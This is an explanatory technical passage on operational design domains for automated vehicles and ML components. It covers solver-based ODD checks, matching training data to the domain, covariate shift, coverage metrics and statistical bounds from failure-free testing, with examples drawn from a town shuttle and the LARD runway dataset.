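    - too_fast_in_rain
```

The last module means "normal_limits and not too_fast_in_rain". Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 35 km/h in 7 mm of rain per hour and every other condition is fine. Both figures are within the normal limits, so the first module is true. The second is also true, because 7 is more than 5 and 35 is more than 30. The formula becomes "true and not true", which is false, and the solver returns UNSAT. The shuttle is outside its ODD until it slows to 30 km/h.

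### When a value is missing

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 25 km/h in 2 mm of rain, but its visibility sensor has stopped reporting. The shuttle is still either inside or outside its ODD, but the software cannot determine which, so it needs a third truth value, "unknown".

The logician Stephen Kleene devised a widely used set of rules for this. A list of conditions joined by "and" is false if any of them is false. If none is false but at least one is unknown, the result is unknown. The shuttle's status is unknown at 25 km/h in 2 mm of rain. At 35 km/h in 7 mm of rain, it would be outside its ODD whatever the visibility, because it would already have broken another limit. A missing temperature reading would not matter in either case, because the ODD sets no limit on temperature.

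ASAM requires an ODD language to resolve every uncertain case as either "inside" or "outside". The safer choice depends on how the result will be used. A shuttle deciding whether to keep driving should treat "unknown" as outside. An investigator judging the maker's safety record should be wary of doing the same, because the safety claim covers only conditions inside the ODD. If every crash with a failed visibility sensor counted as outside, those crashes would be left out of the record, and the maker could improve it by using less reliable sensors.

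A solver doesn't produce the third value by itself. If the file of current conditions omits visibility, Z3 can assign it any value, such as 200 m, and return SAT. This shows only that the shuttle could be inside. To check whether it could also be outside, the engineer runs a second query with the same conditions and the opposite formula, "not shuttle_odd".

| Conditions and ODD | Conditions and not ODD | Conclusion |
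|---|---|---|
| SAT | UNSAT | Inside |
| UNSAT | SAT | Outside |
| SAT | SAT | Unknown |
| UNSAT | UNSAT | The reported conditions contradict each other |

The two queries also handle imprecise readings. If the rain gauge shows only that rainfall is between 9 and 11 mm, both return SAT, so the status is unknown.

Kleene's rules are simpler to run, but their result can depend on how the drafter phrased the ODD. Suppose the drafter wrote the rain rule as two cases: "rain up to 5 mm and speed up to 40 km/h, or rain above 5 mm and speed up to 30 km/h". The shuttle is travelling at 25 km/h, and its software can determine only that rain is below 10 mm. Each case evaluates to "unknown", so Kleene's rules return "unknown" for the whole rule. But 25 km/h is acceptable in either case, so the pair of queries correctly returns "inside".

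### Comparing the shuttle with the town

The council can write its target operational domain in the same form. Suppose this includes rain of up to 15 mm per hour and the Saturday market that closes a lane. To find out whether the whole target domain lies within the ODD, the solver looks for a point that belongs to the first but not the second:

target and not shuttle_odd

An UNSAT result would prove that no such point exists. A SAT result comes with a counterexample, a specific set of conditions that the town expects but the shuttle's makers did not design for.

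The first counterexample might be of little use. If the target allows any speed up to 40 km/h, the solver could return 35 km/h in 7 mm of rain. That point is outside the ODD, but the shuttle can deal with it by slowing down. ASAM makes a related distinction when it compares an imaginary vehicle with a city. The vehicle's top speed is 50 km/h and the city's traffic moves at up to 60 km/h, which is not a problem as long as the vehicle can cope with faster traffic around it. The problems are dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, which occur in the city but lie outside the vehicle's ODD.

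The council needs to know whether there are conditions in which no speed is acceptable. Driving more slowly never breaks any of the shuttle's limits, so the council can set the speed to 10 km/h and run the query again. The solver might now return 12 mm of rain per hour, which is a real gap between the town's conditions and the shuttle's limits. If the council removes rain above 10 mm per hour from the target and repeats the query, the next counterexample is the closed lane on market day. After the council removes that too, the solver returns UNSAT, and the list of gaps is complete for the conditions the council wrote down.

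A counterexample doesn't show how often its conditions occur. Rain of 12 mm per hour might stop the service for two hours a year or fifty, and the council would have to check the town's rainfall records to find out.

### Giving vague words a measurable meaning

None of these checks work on a phrase like "heavy traffic" until someone defines it. ASAM lists traffic volume, density and flow rate as possible measures. Flow equals density multiplied by speed, so the same flow can occur at different densities. Twenty vehicles per kilometre moving at 40 km/h produce a flow of 800 vehicles per hour, and so do 80 vehicles per kilometre moving at 10 km/h. A limit on flow would either allow both or exclude both. If the shuttle has trouble with small gaps between vehicles, its makers should limit density.

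A definition of heavy traffic based on vehicle density also has to state the length of road and the period over which to measure the density. Four cars waiting at a red light might occupy 25 m, which is a density of 160 vehicles per kilometre if measured over that stretch alone. A usable definition might be "more than 50 vehicles per kilometre in any lane, averaged over the next 200 m and the past minute", provided that the shuttle can observe that much road.

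Definitions can leave gaps between categories. One example in ASAM's concept paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm per hour with drops larger than 1 mm, and another defines light rain as less than 5 mm per hour with drops smaller than 1 mm. Rain of 8 mm per hour with 0.8 mm drops fits neither definition. The figures only illustrate syntax, but in a real ODD that used them, a limit on "heavy rain" would not apply to that rain. A drafter can use a solver to find such gaps by searching for rainfall that fits no category, and to find overlaps by searching for rainfall that fits two.

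An ODD's meaning can change when the vocabulary it uses is revised. Connected Places Catapult warns that if a new edition widens the meaning of "heavy rain", every ODD that permits heavy rain becomes wider too, although nobody has edited it. If the new edition adds a condition, a permissive ODD allows it automatically, so the vehicle may drive in conditions its makers never considered. A restrictive ODD excludes the new condition, and a search for relevant tests then omits every scenario that contains it, even if the vehicle will meet it on the road. Connected Places Catapult recommends tying each ODD to one version of the vocabulary and having software check that the versions match.

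### What a solver can and cannot establish

Besides membership and inclusion, a solver can prove that an ODD is consistent, meaning that at least one point satisfies it, but this is a weak guarantee. Suppose a second drafter, to avoid delaying other traffic, adds a rule that the shuttle must travel at 35 km/h or more on Station Road. In rain above 5 mm, the shuttle would then have to travel below 30 km/h and at least 35 km/h at once. The consistency check still returns SAT, because both rules can be met on dry days. To find the conflict, someone has to ask the solver for a permitted speed on Station Road in heavier rain. A reviewer should therefore run the consistency check separately for each combination of conditions in which the service has to operate.

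A solver also can't detect that a consistent formula is wrong. In an exercise in ASAM's concept paper, the drafter adds a condition called "too cold". The text and one version of the code set the threshold at 20 °C, while the other version sets it at −20 °C. A solver could show that the two versions differ, but only a person who knows what the drafter intended could choose between them.

A precisely stated limit can still be impractical. Connected Places Catapult argues that an ODD for a Level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle commits to them. Its example is an ODD that includes multi-lane highways but excludes being overtaken. Software can easily check that rule, but the vehicle cannot stop another driver from overtaking it.

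The solver also can't check whether the ODD includes the right attributes. The shuttle's ODD has no attribute for the sun's angle, so every check can succeed while glare from a wet road hides a cyclist. The values given to the solver must also be accurate. If leaves block the rain gauge and it reports 2 mm during a cloudburst, Z3 will correctly prove that the reported conditions are inside the ODD, even if the actual conditions are outside it.

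## Comparing the domain with the training data

A solver can prove that a rainy evening lies within the shuttle's ODD, but not that the shuttle will detect a pedestrian in the rain. The shuttle detects pedestrians with a machine-learning model, which its makers trained on images with pedestrians marked by hand instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The model's reliability in a given condition depends largely on whether the training images included similar conditions, so the makers have to compare the ODD with the data they collected.

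### A set of conditions and a sample of images

The shuttle's ODD is a set of points with eight coordinates, one for each attribute. A training set is a finite sample of points with far more coordinates, about 3.1 million for a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Some conditions appear more often than others in the training set, whereas the ODD only states which conditions are permitted. The ODD permits both a dry day and 9 mm of rain per hour, but the training set might contain 50,000 dry images and only twelve from such heavy rain. The ODD also has a sharp limit at 10 mm per hour, while the training data become sparser as the rain gets heavier.

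One combination of attribute values, such as 30 km/h on a lit street in light rain, fits many images with different people, shadows and shopfronts. An image can also fit more than one combination. For example, a photograph taken at 45 km/h may look the same as one taken at 35 km/h, although the shuttle is inside its ODD only at the lower speed.

An input is familiar if it resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Since an input can also be inside or outside the ODD, there are four cases:

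| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A pedestrian on a dry, mapped street at noon | A pedestrian on a lit street at night in 9 mm of rain, when the makers recorded no such nights |
| Outside the ODD | The same street at noon, with the shuttle travelling at 45 km/h | A street covered in snow, when the makers recorded no snow |

The rainy night is the most serious problem for the safety claim, because the claim states that risk is low in those conditions even though the model had no similar examples. The makers can either record such nights or remove them from the ODD. At 45 km/h the model may work perfectly, but the shuttle might not be able to stop in time. Checking the speedometer would catch the excess speed, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not.

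*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the ODD as a region of the real world and the model as a smaller region that only approximates it. In its example of a traffic-sign detector for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but may be outside the model's region. The model's region also has holes, where a familiar input can still produce an error, because engineers who tune the training for the best overall score may end up with a model that never learned one particular sign. More images would help with the rare sign, but a hole may require a change to the model or its training.

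This picture has no separate place for inputs that are familiar but outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also draw the training distribution entirely inside the ODD, because developers normally collect data to represent the ODD. They acknowledge that the two need not be related, and when they checked a real training set, more than a third of its images were outside the ODD.

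### When every listed attribute matches

A dataset can match the ODD on every attribute and still lack conditions in which the system will operate. Suppose the shuttle's makers recorded all their images between May and August, covering every permitted combination of rain, light and speed. In December, bare trees cast striped shadows across the road and pedestrians wear dark coats. The ODD does not mention the season, so comparing the dataset with it would not reveal the gap. A replacement camera with a different lens or a newly painted cycle lane could create the same kind of gap.

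Experiments on automated landing show how large the effect can be. LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset of images of runways seen from approaching aircraft. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version, in which images from the same planned aircraft positions were generated with five different tools, some based on satellite photographs and others on flight simulators. The ODD was the same for all five. A model trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. The model trained on all five sources had the best average score.

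Dario and colleagues tested a runway detector on 2,212 synthetic LARD images, then degraded the images with blur or noise without changing the recorded position and angles of the aircraft. The detector made an error on 20% of the original images, 62% of those with the strongest blur, and 82% of those with the strongest noise. A check of the aircraft's position and angles would have given the same result for the original and degraded images.

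Adding attributes to the ODD only partly solves the problem, since nobody can list every way images differ. It is often more practical to vary the data by recording in several seasons and with several cameras. Deriving the ODD from operating records, as Christensen and colleagues do, has the same problem, because the records contain only the attributes someone chose to log.

### Covariate shift and average accuracy

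A change in the mix of inputs, with no change in the correct answer for each, is called covariate shift. If x is an image and y is its correct label, then p(x), the distribution of images, changes, while p(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given image, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list several causes:

- A fault, such as a camera that begins to blur its images.
- A change in the surroundings, such as more fog than the designers expected.
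- A biased sample, often because some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to record.
- A move to a new place, as when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain.

Some of these changes take the system outside its ODD, but others occur within it. For example, a wet November changes the shuttle's mix of images without exceeding any of the ODD's limits.

Such a shift can make an average test score misleading. Suppose the makers test their pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, of which 100, or 1%, show heavy but permitted rain after dark. The detector is wrong on 50 images, so its accuracy is 99.5%. All 50 errors could be among the 100 rainy night images, which would make the error rate there 50%. In general, if a condition makes up a share w of the test images and the overall error rate is e, the error rate in that condition can be as high as

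e / w

or 100%, if that is smaller. If only 50 of the images had shown rain after dark, the detector could have failed on every one and still scored 99.5%.

Now suppose that rainy nights make up 10% of the images in November, and that all the errors do occur on those nights. The overall error rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, although neither the model nor the correct answer to any image has changed.

The makers should report the error rate separately for each important condition, which takes more data than reporting an average. If the detector made no errors on 100 independent images of rainy nights, its true error rate there could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 independent images without an error. Frames from a single drive are too similar to count as independent.

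Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). If the council reserves a red-painted lane for buses, the images stay the same but the correct response to them changes. Checking whether the images resemble the training data cannot reveal this, so someone has to tell the system's makers about the new rule.

### What the guidance asks of developers

The most detailed guidance on matching data to an ODD comes from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a definition of ODD close to J3016's but applies it to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the learned model. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that developers also describe the operational domain and a concept of operations, and use the constituent's ODD to manage their data. EASA does not prescribe a format or method for writing these descriptions.

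A learned component needs its own ODD because its inputs differ from those of the whole vehicle. The shortest sight line on the shuttle's route is 25 m. If the camera's image is 1,024 pixels high and covers 60° vertically, a person 1.7 m tall at that distance is about 60 pixels high. The detector therefore has to recognise people as small as 60 pixels. The makers cannot check their training images directly against a sight line in metres, but they can count how many contain a person that small.

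EASA's guidance is not yet binding. Its proposed Issue 03, which opened for a ten-week consultation in June 2026, would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

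The corresponding industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been drafting it under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave the publication target that month as June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

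*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the process the standard is expected to require. Developers first describe where the whole system will operate. They then derive the ODD of the learned component and give each parameter a range and, where it makes sense, a distribution. Finally, they trace between the ODD and the dataset in both directions to find parts of the ODD with no data and data outside the ODD.

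AMLAS, a University of York method that is not limited to aviation, guides developers through a safety case for a learned component, from its safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. Hodge and colleagues, two of whom helped to write AMLAS, express four of York's criteria for data in terms of the ODD. The data should be complete (covering the ODD), relevant (containing nothing from outside it), accurate (free of unintended shifts introduced by collection or processing) and balanced (with a mix of examples that suits its purpose). They also call for independent testers to have a separate dataset that the developers cannot use during training.

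### Completeness and representativeness

In the definitions that Cappi and colleagues adopt, completeness is the extent to which a dataset covers the ODD "according to the specified criteria". A dataset is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter's distribution matches the one the developers specified.

Whether the training data is complete depends on the criteria. Two images are enough if the shuttle's makers require only one with rain and one without, but they may need thousands if they divide the rain into ten bands and combine these with light and speed. Several numerical measures of coverage can make such criteria precise.

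Representativeness, as defined here, considers each parameter separately, so a representative dataset can still lack some combinations of conditions. Suppose the makers expect rain 20% of the time and darkness 30% of the time. Of their 10,000 images, 2,000 show rain, all by day, and 3,000 show darkness, all in dry weather. Both parameters match their specified distributions exactly. If rain is equally likely by day and by night, the system will operate in rain after dark 6% of the time, but the dataset has no images of those conditions. The makers can fix this by specifying a joint distribution for conditions that interact.

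A representative dataset can also contain too few examples of rare conditions, as the test set with 1% rainy nights did. The makers can add extra rainy nights to the training data, test the detector separately in each condition, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. Their estimate of the average error rate would then still represent service conditions, even though the training set no longer would.

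Rabe proposes a way to automate such checks. His method divides the ODD into scenarios, each combining the vehicle's movement, other road users and the surroundings, and maps each scenario to the data points that show it. Software can then test whether every scenario has data, whether each has enough, and whether the distribution is biased. Developers add data where the checks fail and remove data points that the scenarios do not need. Removing data is risky because two images of the same scenario may look redundant but differ in season or camera, which the attributes leave out.

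### The LARD runway dataset

Cappi and colleagues worked through the whole process for LARD. Their system was meant to locate a runway in a camera image during landing, so that software could calculate the aircraft's position. They first limited six parameters of the approach geometry, including a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a sideways angle of up to 4° and a roll of up to 10°. These limits define an "approach cone". The ODD also required the runway to have standard markings and be fully visible, and the aircraft to be inside only one runway's approach cone.

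At first, translating this into images gave only "all images that could be seen during a landing", which nobody can check. The team made it usable in two ways. First, they used the aircraft's position and angles and the properties of the camera to calculate where the runway would appear in the image and how large it would be. Second, they asked experts which visible features matter. The runway's outline and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the model should work without them. The colour of the surrounding land should make no difference. This last group is especially useful because developers can use it to decide what to vary in the training data.

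They then compared the images with these requirements:

| Condition in the ODD | Parameter in the image | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | Size of the runway | Few images with a large, close runway |
| Position and angles of the aircraft | Place of the runway in the frame | Similar in the training and test sets, but real footage tended towards the lower right |
| Weather and light | Brightness and contrast | No bad weather or realistic night images |

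The image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team restricted the ODD to clear daylight. Narrowing the ODD to fit the data is legitimate if the aircraft then stays out of the excluded conditions, but here the restriction came from the image generator, not the landing system. The team later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can generate both kinds of scene. They left for future work the question of whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough.

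To assess representativeness, they assumed that the test set represented the ODD and compared the training set with it. This reveals differences between the two sets but not gaps they share. If neither contained a runway in low winter sun, for example, the training set would still appear representative.

Dario and colleagues later found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%, were inside the approach cone. Cappi and colleagues had reported that the training positions covered the whole cone. Both findings can be true, because a dataset can cover an ODD and also extend beyond it. In York's terms, the data were complete with respect to position but not relevant. The 7,868 images also showed only 27 runways, so the number of images greatly overstates their variety.

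Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the cone before training, as the relevance criterion requires. Bougacha and colleagues tested the alternative on 8,178 runways just outside the limits of their revised ODD. A model trained only on runways inside the ODD detected 4,632 of them, and one trained on runways inside and outside it detected 7,808. The second model scored lower on the strict test (0.63 against 0.70 on a standard measure of detection) because that test counted its extra detections as false alarms. There is a good case for training on such images, because an aircraft that drifts slightly outside the cone still needs to locate the runway. The images should be labeled as outside the ODD, and the makers should not count them as evidence for the safety claim.

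The original ODD was also too narrow for most commercial flying. LARD's first version covered only airports with one runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. LARD 2.0 covers 260 airports, many of them with several runways. Its makers planned almost 150,000 images but kept about 110,000. They discarded images in which, for example, the software had placed the aircraft inside a hillside or the runway markings were missing. Mountain airports probably lost more images than others, so developers need to recheck completeness on the remaining images. LARD 2.0 still covers only clear daylight, partly because some of its sources cannot simulate other conditions.

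## Measuring how much of the domain has been tested

After training the pedestrian detector, the shuttle's makers test the whole vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road. An authority will want to know how much of the ODD those tests covered. The makers usually answer with a percentage, which depends as much on how they divided the ODD as on what they tested.

### What a coverage figure counts

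To measure coverage, testers divide the range of each attribute into classes. A combination of one class from each attribute is a cell, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

If the shuttle's makers divided rain only into light, moderate and heavy, three tests at 1, 5 and 8 mm per hour would cover 100% of the permitted rain. If they used ten bands of 1 mm per hour, the same tests would cover 30%.

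*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports two very different coverage figures for highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. The paper defines ten categories of scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in, and 18 tags, such as "truck". Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, which counts as 100% coverage. But only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to any of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise that figure to 100%, but so would a single category called "driving on a motorway", which would be useless for choosing tests.

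### Pairs and triples of conditions

Suppose a system has ten attributes and testers divide each into four classes. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. Running them all at one minute per test would take about two years.

Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, requires much less than testing every combination of all the attributes. For any choice of t attributes, every combination of their classes must occur in at least one test, regardless of the other attributes. The method assumes that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide.

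| | Ways to choose the attributes | Combinations for each choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (t = 2) | 45 | 4² = 16 | 720 |
| Triples (t = 3) | 120 | 4³ = 64 | 7,680 |

One test covers 45 pairs, so covering all 720 takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests. The same test covers 120 triples, so covering all 7,680 triples takes at least 7,680 / 120 = 64 tests.

With ten attributes, 16 tests cannot cover every pair. If they did, no pair could occur twice, and each class would appear in exactly four tests. Any test would then share each of its ten classes with three other tests, making 30 matches. Since there are only 15 other tests, at least one would share two classes with it, repeating a pair. A similar argument rules out 64 tests for the triples. Software can still find a suite of a few dozen tests that covers all the pairs.

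But thirty tests can cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680 triples, or 47%. If the shuttle fails to detect cyclists only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the cyclist wears dark clothes, a suite that covers every pair might never trigger the failure.

### Projection coverage

Some conditions deserve more than one test. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted combinatorial testing to allow for this. Their method has five steps:

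1. Experts choose the attributes and divide each into classes, so that every image has one class per attribute.
2. They exclude impossible combinations, such as driving in the second lane of a one-lane road.
3. They give each class a whole-number weight. The number of images a combination requires is the product of its weights, so if heavy rain has weight 3 and darkness has weight 2, the pair requires six images.
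4. They choose k, the number of attributes to consider together, and count the images in every combination of k classes. Images beyond the required number earn no credit.
5. They divide the credited images by the required ones:

coverage = Σ min(images present, images required) / Σ images required

The paper's small example has three attributes with three classes each, and every class has weight 2. Its six data points form three groups of identical points, with three, two and one points respectively, and the groups differ in every attribute. For k = 1, each class requires two data points, so each attribute scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 out of 6, and coverage is 15/18, or 83%. For k = 2, coverage is 18/108, or 17%. For k = 3, the same formula gives 6/216, or 3%, so a coverage figure means little without its k and weights.

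Cheng and colleagues also built a prototype for a detector of vehicles ahead. It used three kinds of weather and five attributes with two classes each, such as straight or curved lanes. They started with five images, and their software repeatedly calculated which new image would add the most coverage, which a driving simulator then produced. After six new images, the set covered all 69 possible pairs, but at most 11 of the 72 possible full combinations. The evaluation measured only the growth in coverage, not whether the added images exposed more of the detector's errors.

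Testers can also combine several measures into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for testing in simulated traffic, uses a weighted average of the coverage of single attributes (weight α) and the coverage of pairs (weight 1 − α). If a suite covers 100% of the single classes and 40% of the pairs, it scores 70% with α = 0.5 and 94% with α = 0.9. Because the score depends so much on α, a reviewer should ask for the two coverage figures separately.

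### Searching for empty cells

A list of the cells that no test has reached is often more useful than the percentage, because it shows what to test next, but the list can be very long. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) analyzes 1,104 hours of simulated driving, divided into 113,767 segments, in which 3,702 classes of scenario never occurred. These were too many to examine one by one, so the paper identifies pairs of features that never appeared together.

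Aviation researchers have tried to shorten the list of combinations before testing begins. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret EASA's completeness requirement strictly, so that every relevant combination must contain at least one data point. Their example is VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bands, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft pass each other into 60. These three variables alone give 192,000 combinations.

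The team then removed combinations that cannot lead to a collision. For instance, a large gap in altitude cannot close in time if the aircraft will pass within a few seconds. This reduced the number of combinations by about 60%. Software then listed the remaining combinations that earlier simulations had not reached. The team removed a combination only if it was provably impossible or not critical, and kept doubtful ones. An authority should still see what was removed, because reported coverage of 100% would refer only to the combinations that remained.

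The team acknowledges that a data point in a cell does not show that the system responded correctly there. A test in which the shuttle hits a mannequin in heavy rain covers that cell as well as a successful test would.

### Weighting conditions by exposure

Counting cells treats a dry weekday morning and a foggy night as equally important, although the shuttle may spend a hundred times as many hours in one as in the other. Exposure-weighted coverage instead adds up the share of operating time, p(c), for every cell c that the tests reached:

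exposure coverage = Σ p(c) over the tested cells

Suppose the shuttle's ODD has 100 cells, and five of them, all dry and in daylight, make up 60% of its service hours. A team that concentrates on difficult conditions and tests only the other 95 cells covers 95% of the cells but only 40% of service hours. A team that tests only the five common cells covers 60% of service hours but only 5% of the cells, and never tests the shuttle in the rain.

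Exposure weights can also correct an average error rate when the mix of tests differs from real operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the expected accuracy there is 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%. The correction works only if the tests included every condition that occurs reasonably often.

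Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial suites alone cannot support a claim about accuracy, because they don't account for how often conditions occur. He is right about estimating an error rate, but combinatorial suites are still good for finding failures. Even a correctly weighted average can hide failures in one group. In another of his examples, a railway system may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are the same size, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the system misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. He therefore requires testers to show that the system meets the limit for each group.

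Several formulas measure how far a set of tests departs from expected operation. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which P(x) is the expected share of condition x and Q(x) is its share of the tests:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

If the shuttle's service is 80% dry and 20% wet but its tests are split evenly between the two, D = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. D would be 0 if the tests had the same shares as the service.

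Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied this measure to 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters. They rated anything below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or more as a failure. The data reached 90% of the altitude bands, but D was 1.04, a failing score. Most of the simulated aircraft were within 500 feet of each other's altitude, whereas the expected distribution, chosen by engineering judgment, extended to 2,800 feet. The same data scored 0.17 on a second measure, Cramér's V, which the team rated "good". By the paper's formula, that value would mean that moving less than 9% of the data could produce the expected distribution. This is hard to reconcile with data so tightly bunched, so the failing result is more credible.

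### What tests without a failure prove

Suppose a system fails in a share p of situations. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

after n tests without a failure, p is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence

If the shuttle yields correctly at all 3,000 pedestrian crossings in a test, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure among the 3,000 would raise that bound to about 0.16%.

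The rule is hard to meet for rare conditions. To show a failure rate below 0.1% in heavy rain after dark, the makers need 3,000 encounters with pedestrians in those conditions. If one encounter in 500 happens in those conditions, the makers would need 1.5 million encounters in ordinary driving to collect that many. They can stage the encounters on a track, but 3,000 repetitions with the same mannequin and the same sprinkler are not independent evidence about pedestrians in general. A change to the driving software restarts the count unless the makers can show that it does not affect the result.

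To estimate a failure rate instead of only bounding it, testers need more data. Wiesbrock gives this approximation for the number of tests at 95% confidence, where d is the acceptable error in the estimate:

n ≥ (1.96 / d)² p

If the true rate is around 0.1% and the testers want to estimate it to within 0.05 percentage points, they need about 15,400 tests, chosen at random in proportion to how often each condition occurs in service.

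### Kinds of situation not yet seen

Testers can also estimate how much of future operation will consist of situations unlike any they have recorded. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, in n observations:

chance that the next situation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

If the makers record 10,000 situations and 40 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about f₁/n = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%. At 500 situations a day, the shuttle would meet about two situations of new kinds daily. The formula works because an observation removed at random would be new to the remaining data only if it was the sole example of its kind, which has a chance of f₁/n. The formula assumes that future situations come from the same mix as the recorded ones.

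The result depends on what counts as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the idea to kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times. They reported that about 95% of operation belonged to kinds seen fewer than five times, both in data from wearable sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. However, they calculated these results from the observed frequencies, which assign no probability to unseen kinds, not from the Good–Turing formula. They also got the wearable-sensor figure only after dividing the data very finely.

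In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues measured how much more data finer categories require. They trained a neural network to sort three-second recordings from highD into categories. They then simulated how many recordings it would take to see every category, plus an unknown one of a given frequency, with 95% confidence.

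| Categories | Recordings needed if the unknown category is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The team's 9,841 training recordings were enough for the coarsest catalogue but not for the other two. Finer catalogues contain rarer categories, which take longer to appear. When the unknown category is by far the rarest, it determines the result, and all three figures are close to the 300,000 that the rule of three gives. The figures are approximate because the team ran fewer simulations than its error target required. The team also balanced the data between lane changes and ordinary driving, so the frequencies differ from those on a real motorway.

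### From the domain to test scenarios

An ODD lists conditions, but testers must also specify what happens over time. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts that the German research project PEGASUS developed a scenario-based method because testing by distance driven alone was impractical. Testers describe a type of event, set numerical ranges for its details, and choose specific values from those ranges for each test.

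The international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, provides a framework for this on motorways and similar roads. It covers three sources of difficulty: obstructed sensors, the behaviour of other traffic, and anything that disturbs control of the vehicle, such as a slippery surface. The system must avoid reasonably foreseeable crashes that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. The shuttle's makers could borrow the method but would need their own catalogue of events for town streets.

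The UN's framework for assessing automated vehicles requires test scenarios that adequately cover the ODD, as de Gelder and colleagues explain. Under the UN's guidance, manufacturers work from the ODD to the situations that can arise in it, and then to the behaviour each situation requires. For the shuttle, part of the result might be:

| Entry in the ODD | Situation | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
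| Mapped town streets | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | Brake and stop before reaching the pedestrian |
| Rain up to 10 mm per hour | Spray hides a cyclist | Slow down until the shuttle can stop within the distance it can see |
| No closed lanes | Roadworks block the lane ahead | Recognise the ODD exit and respond to it |

The manufacturer then varies each situation. In a nominal scenario, the pedestrian waits at the kerb. In a critical one, the pedestrian steps out late, and in a failure scenario a camera stops working at the same moment.

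At 35 km/h the shuttle needs 17 m to stop on a wet road, so it should be able to stop if the pedestrian appears 20 m ahead. If the pedestrian appears 12 m ahead, it cannot stop in time, and the makers have to decide whether a careful driver would have passed the van more slowly. If so, the shuttle should have done the same.

### Testing at the boundary

Limits need separate tests because the correct behaviour changes there. The shuttle has to drive safely in 10 mm of rain but detect that it has left its ODD in 10.5 mm. If its rain gauge can be wrong by 0.5 mm, the makers also need to know what happens when the true rainfall is 10.5 mm and the gauge reads 10 mm.

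Random tests seldom reach the corners of the domain, where several limits meet. If testers choose speed and rainfall independently at random, each evenly across its range, only one test in 400 on average falls within the top 5% of both. They should test the corners deliberately. Because the shuttle must slow to 30 km/h when rain exceeds 5 mm, its corners include 40 km/h in 5 mm of rain and 30 km/h in 10 mm, both at the minimum visibility of 150 m. A test at 31 km/h in 6 mm of rain is just outside the domain.

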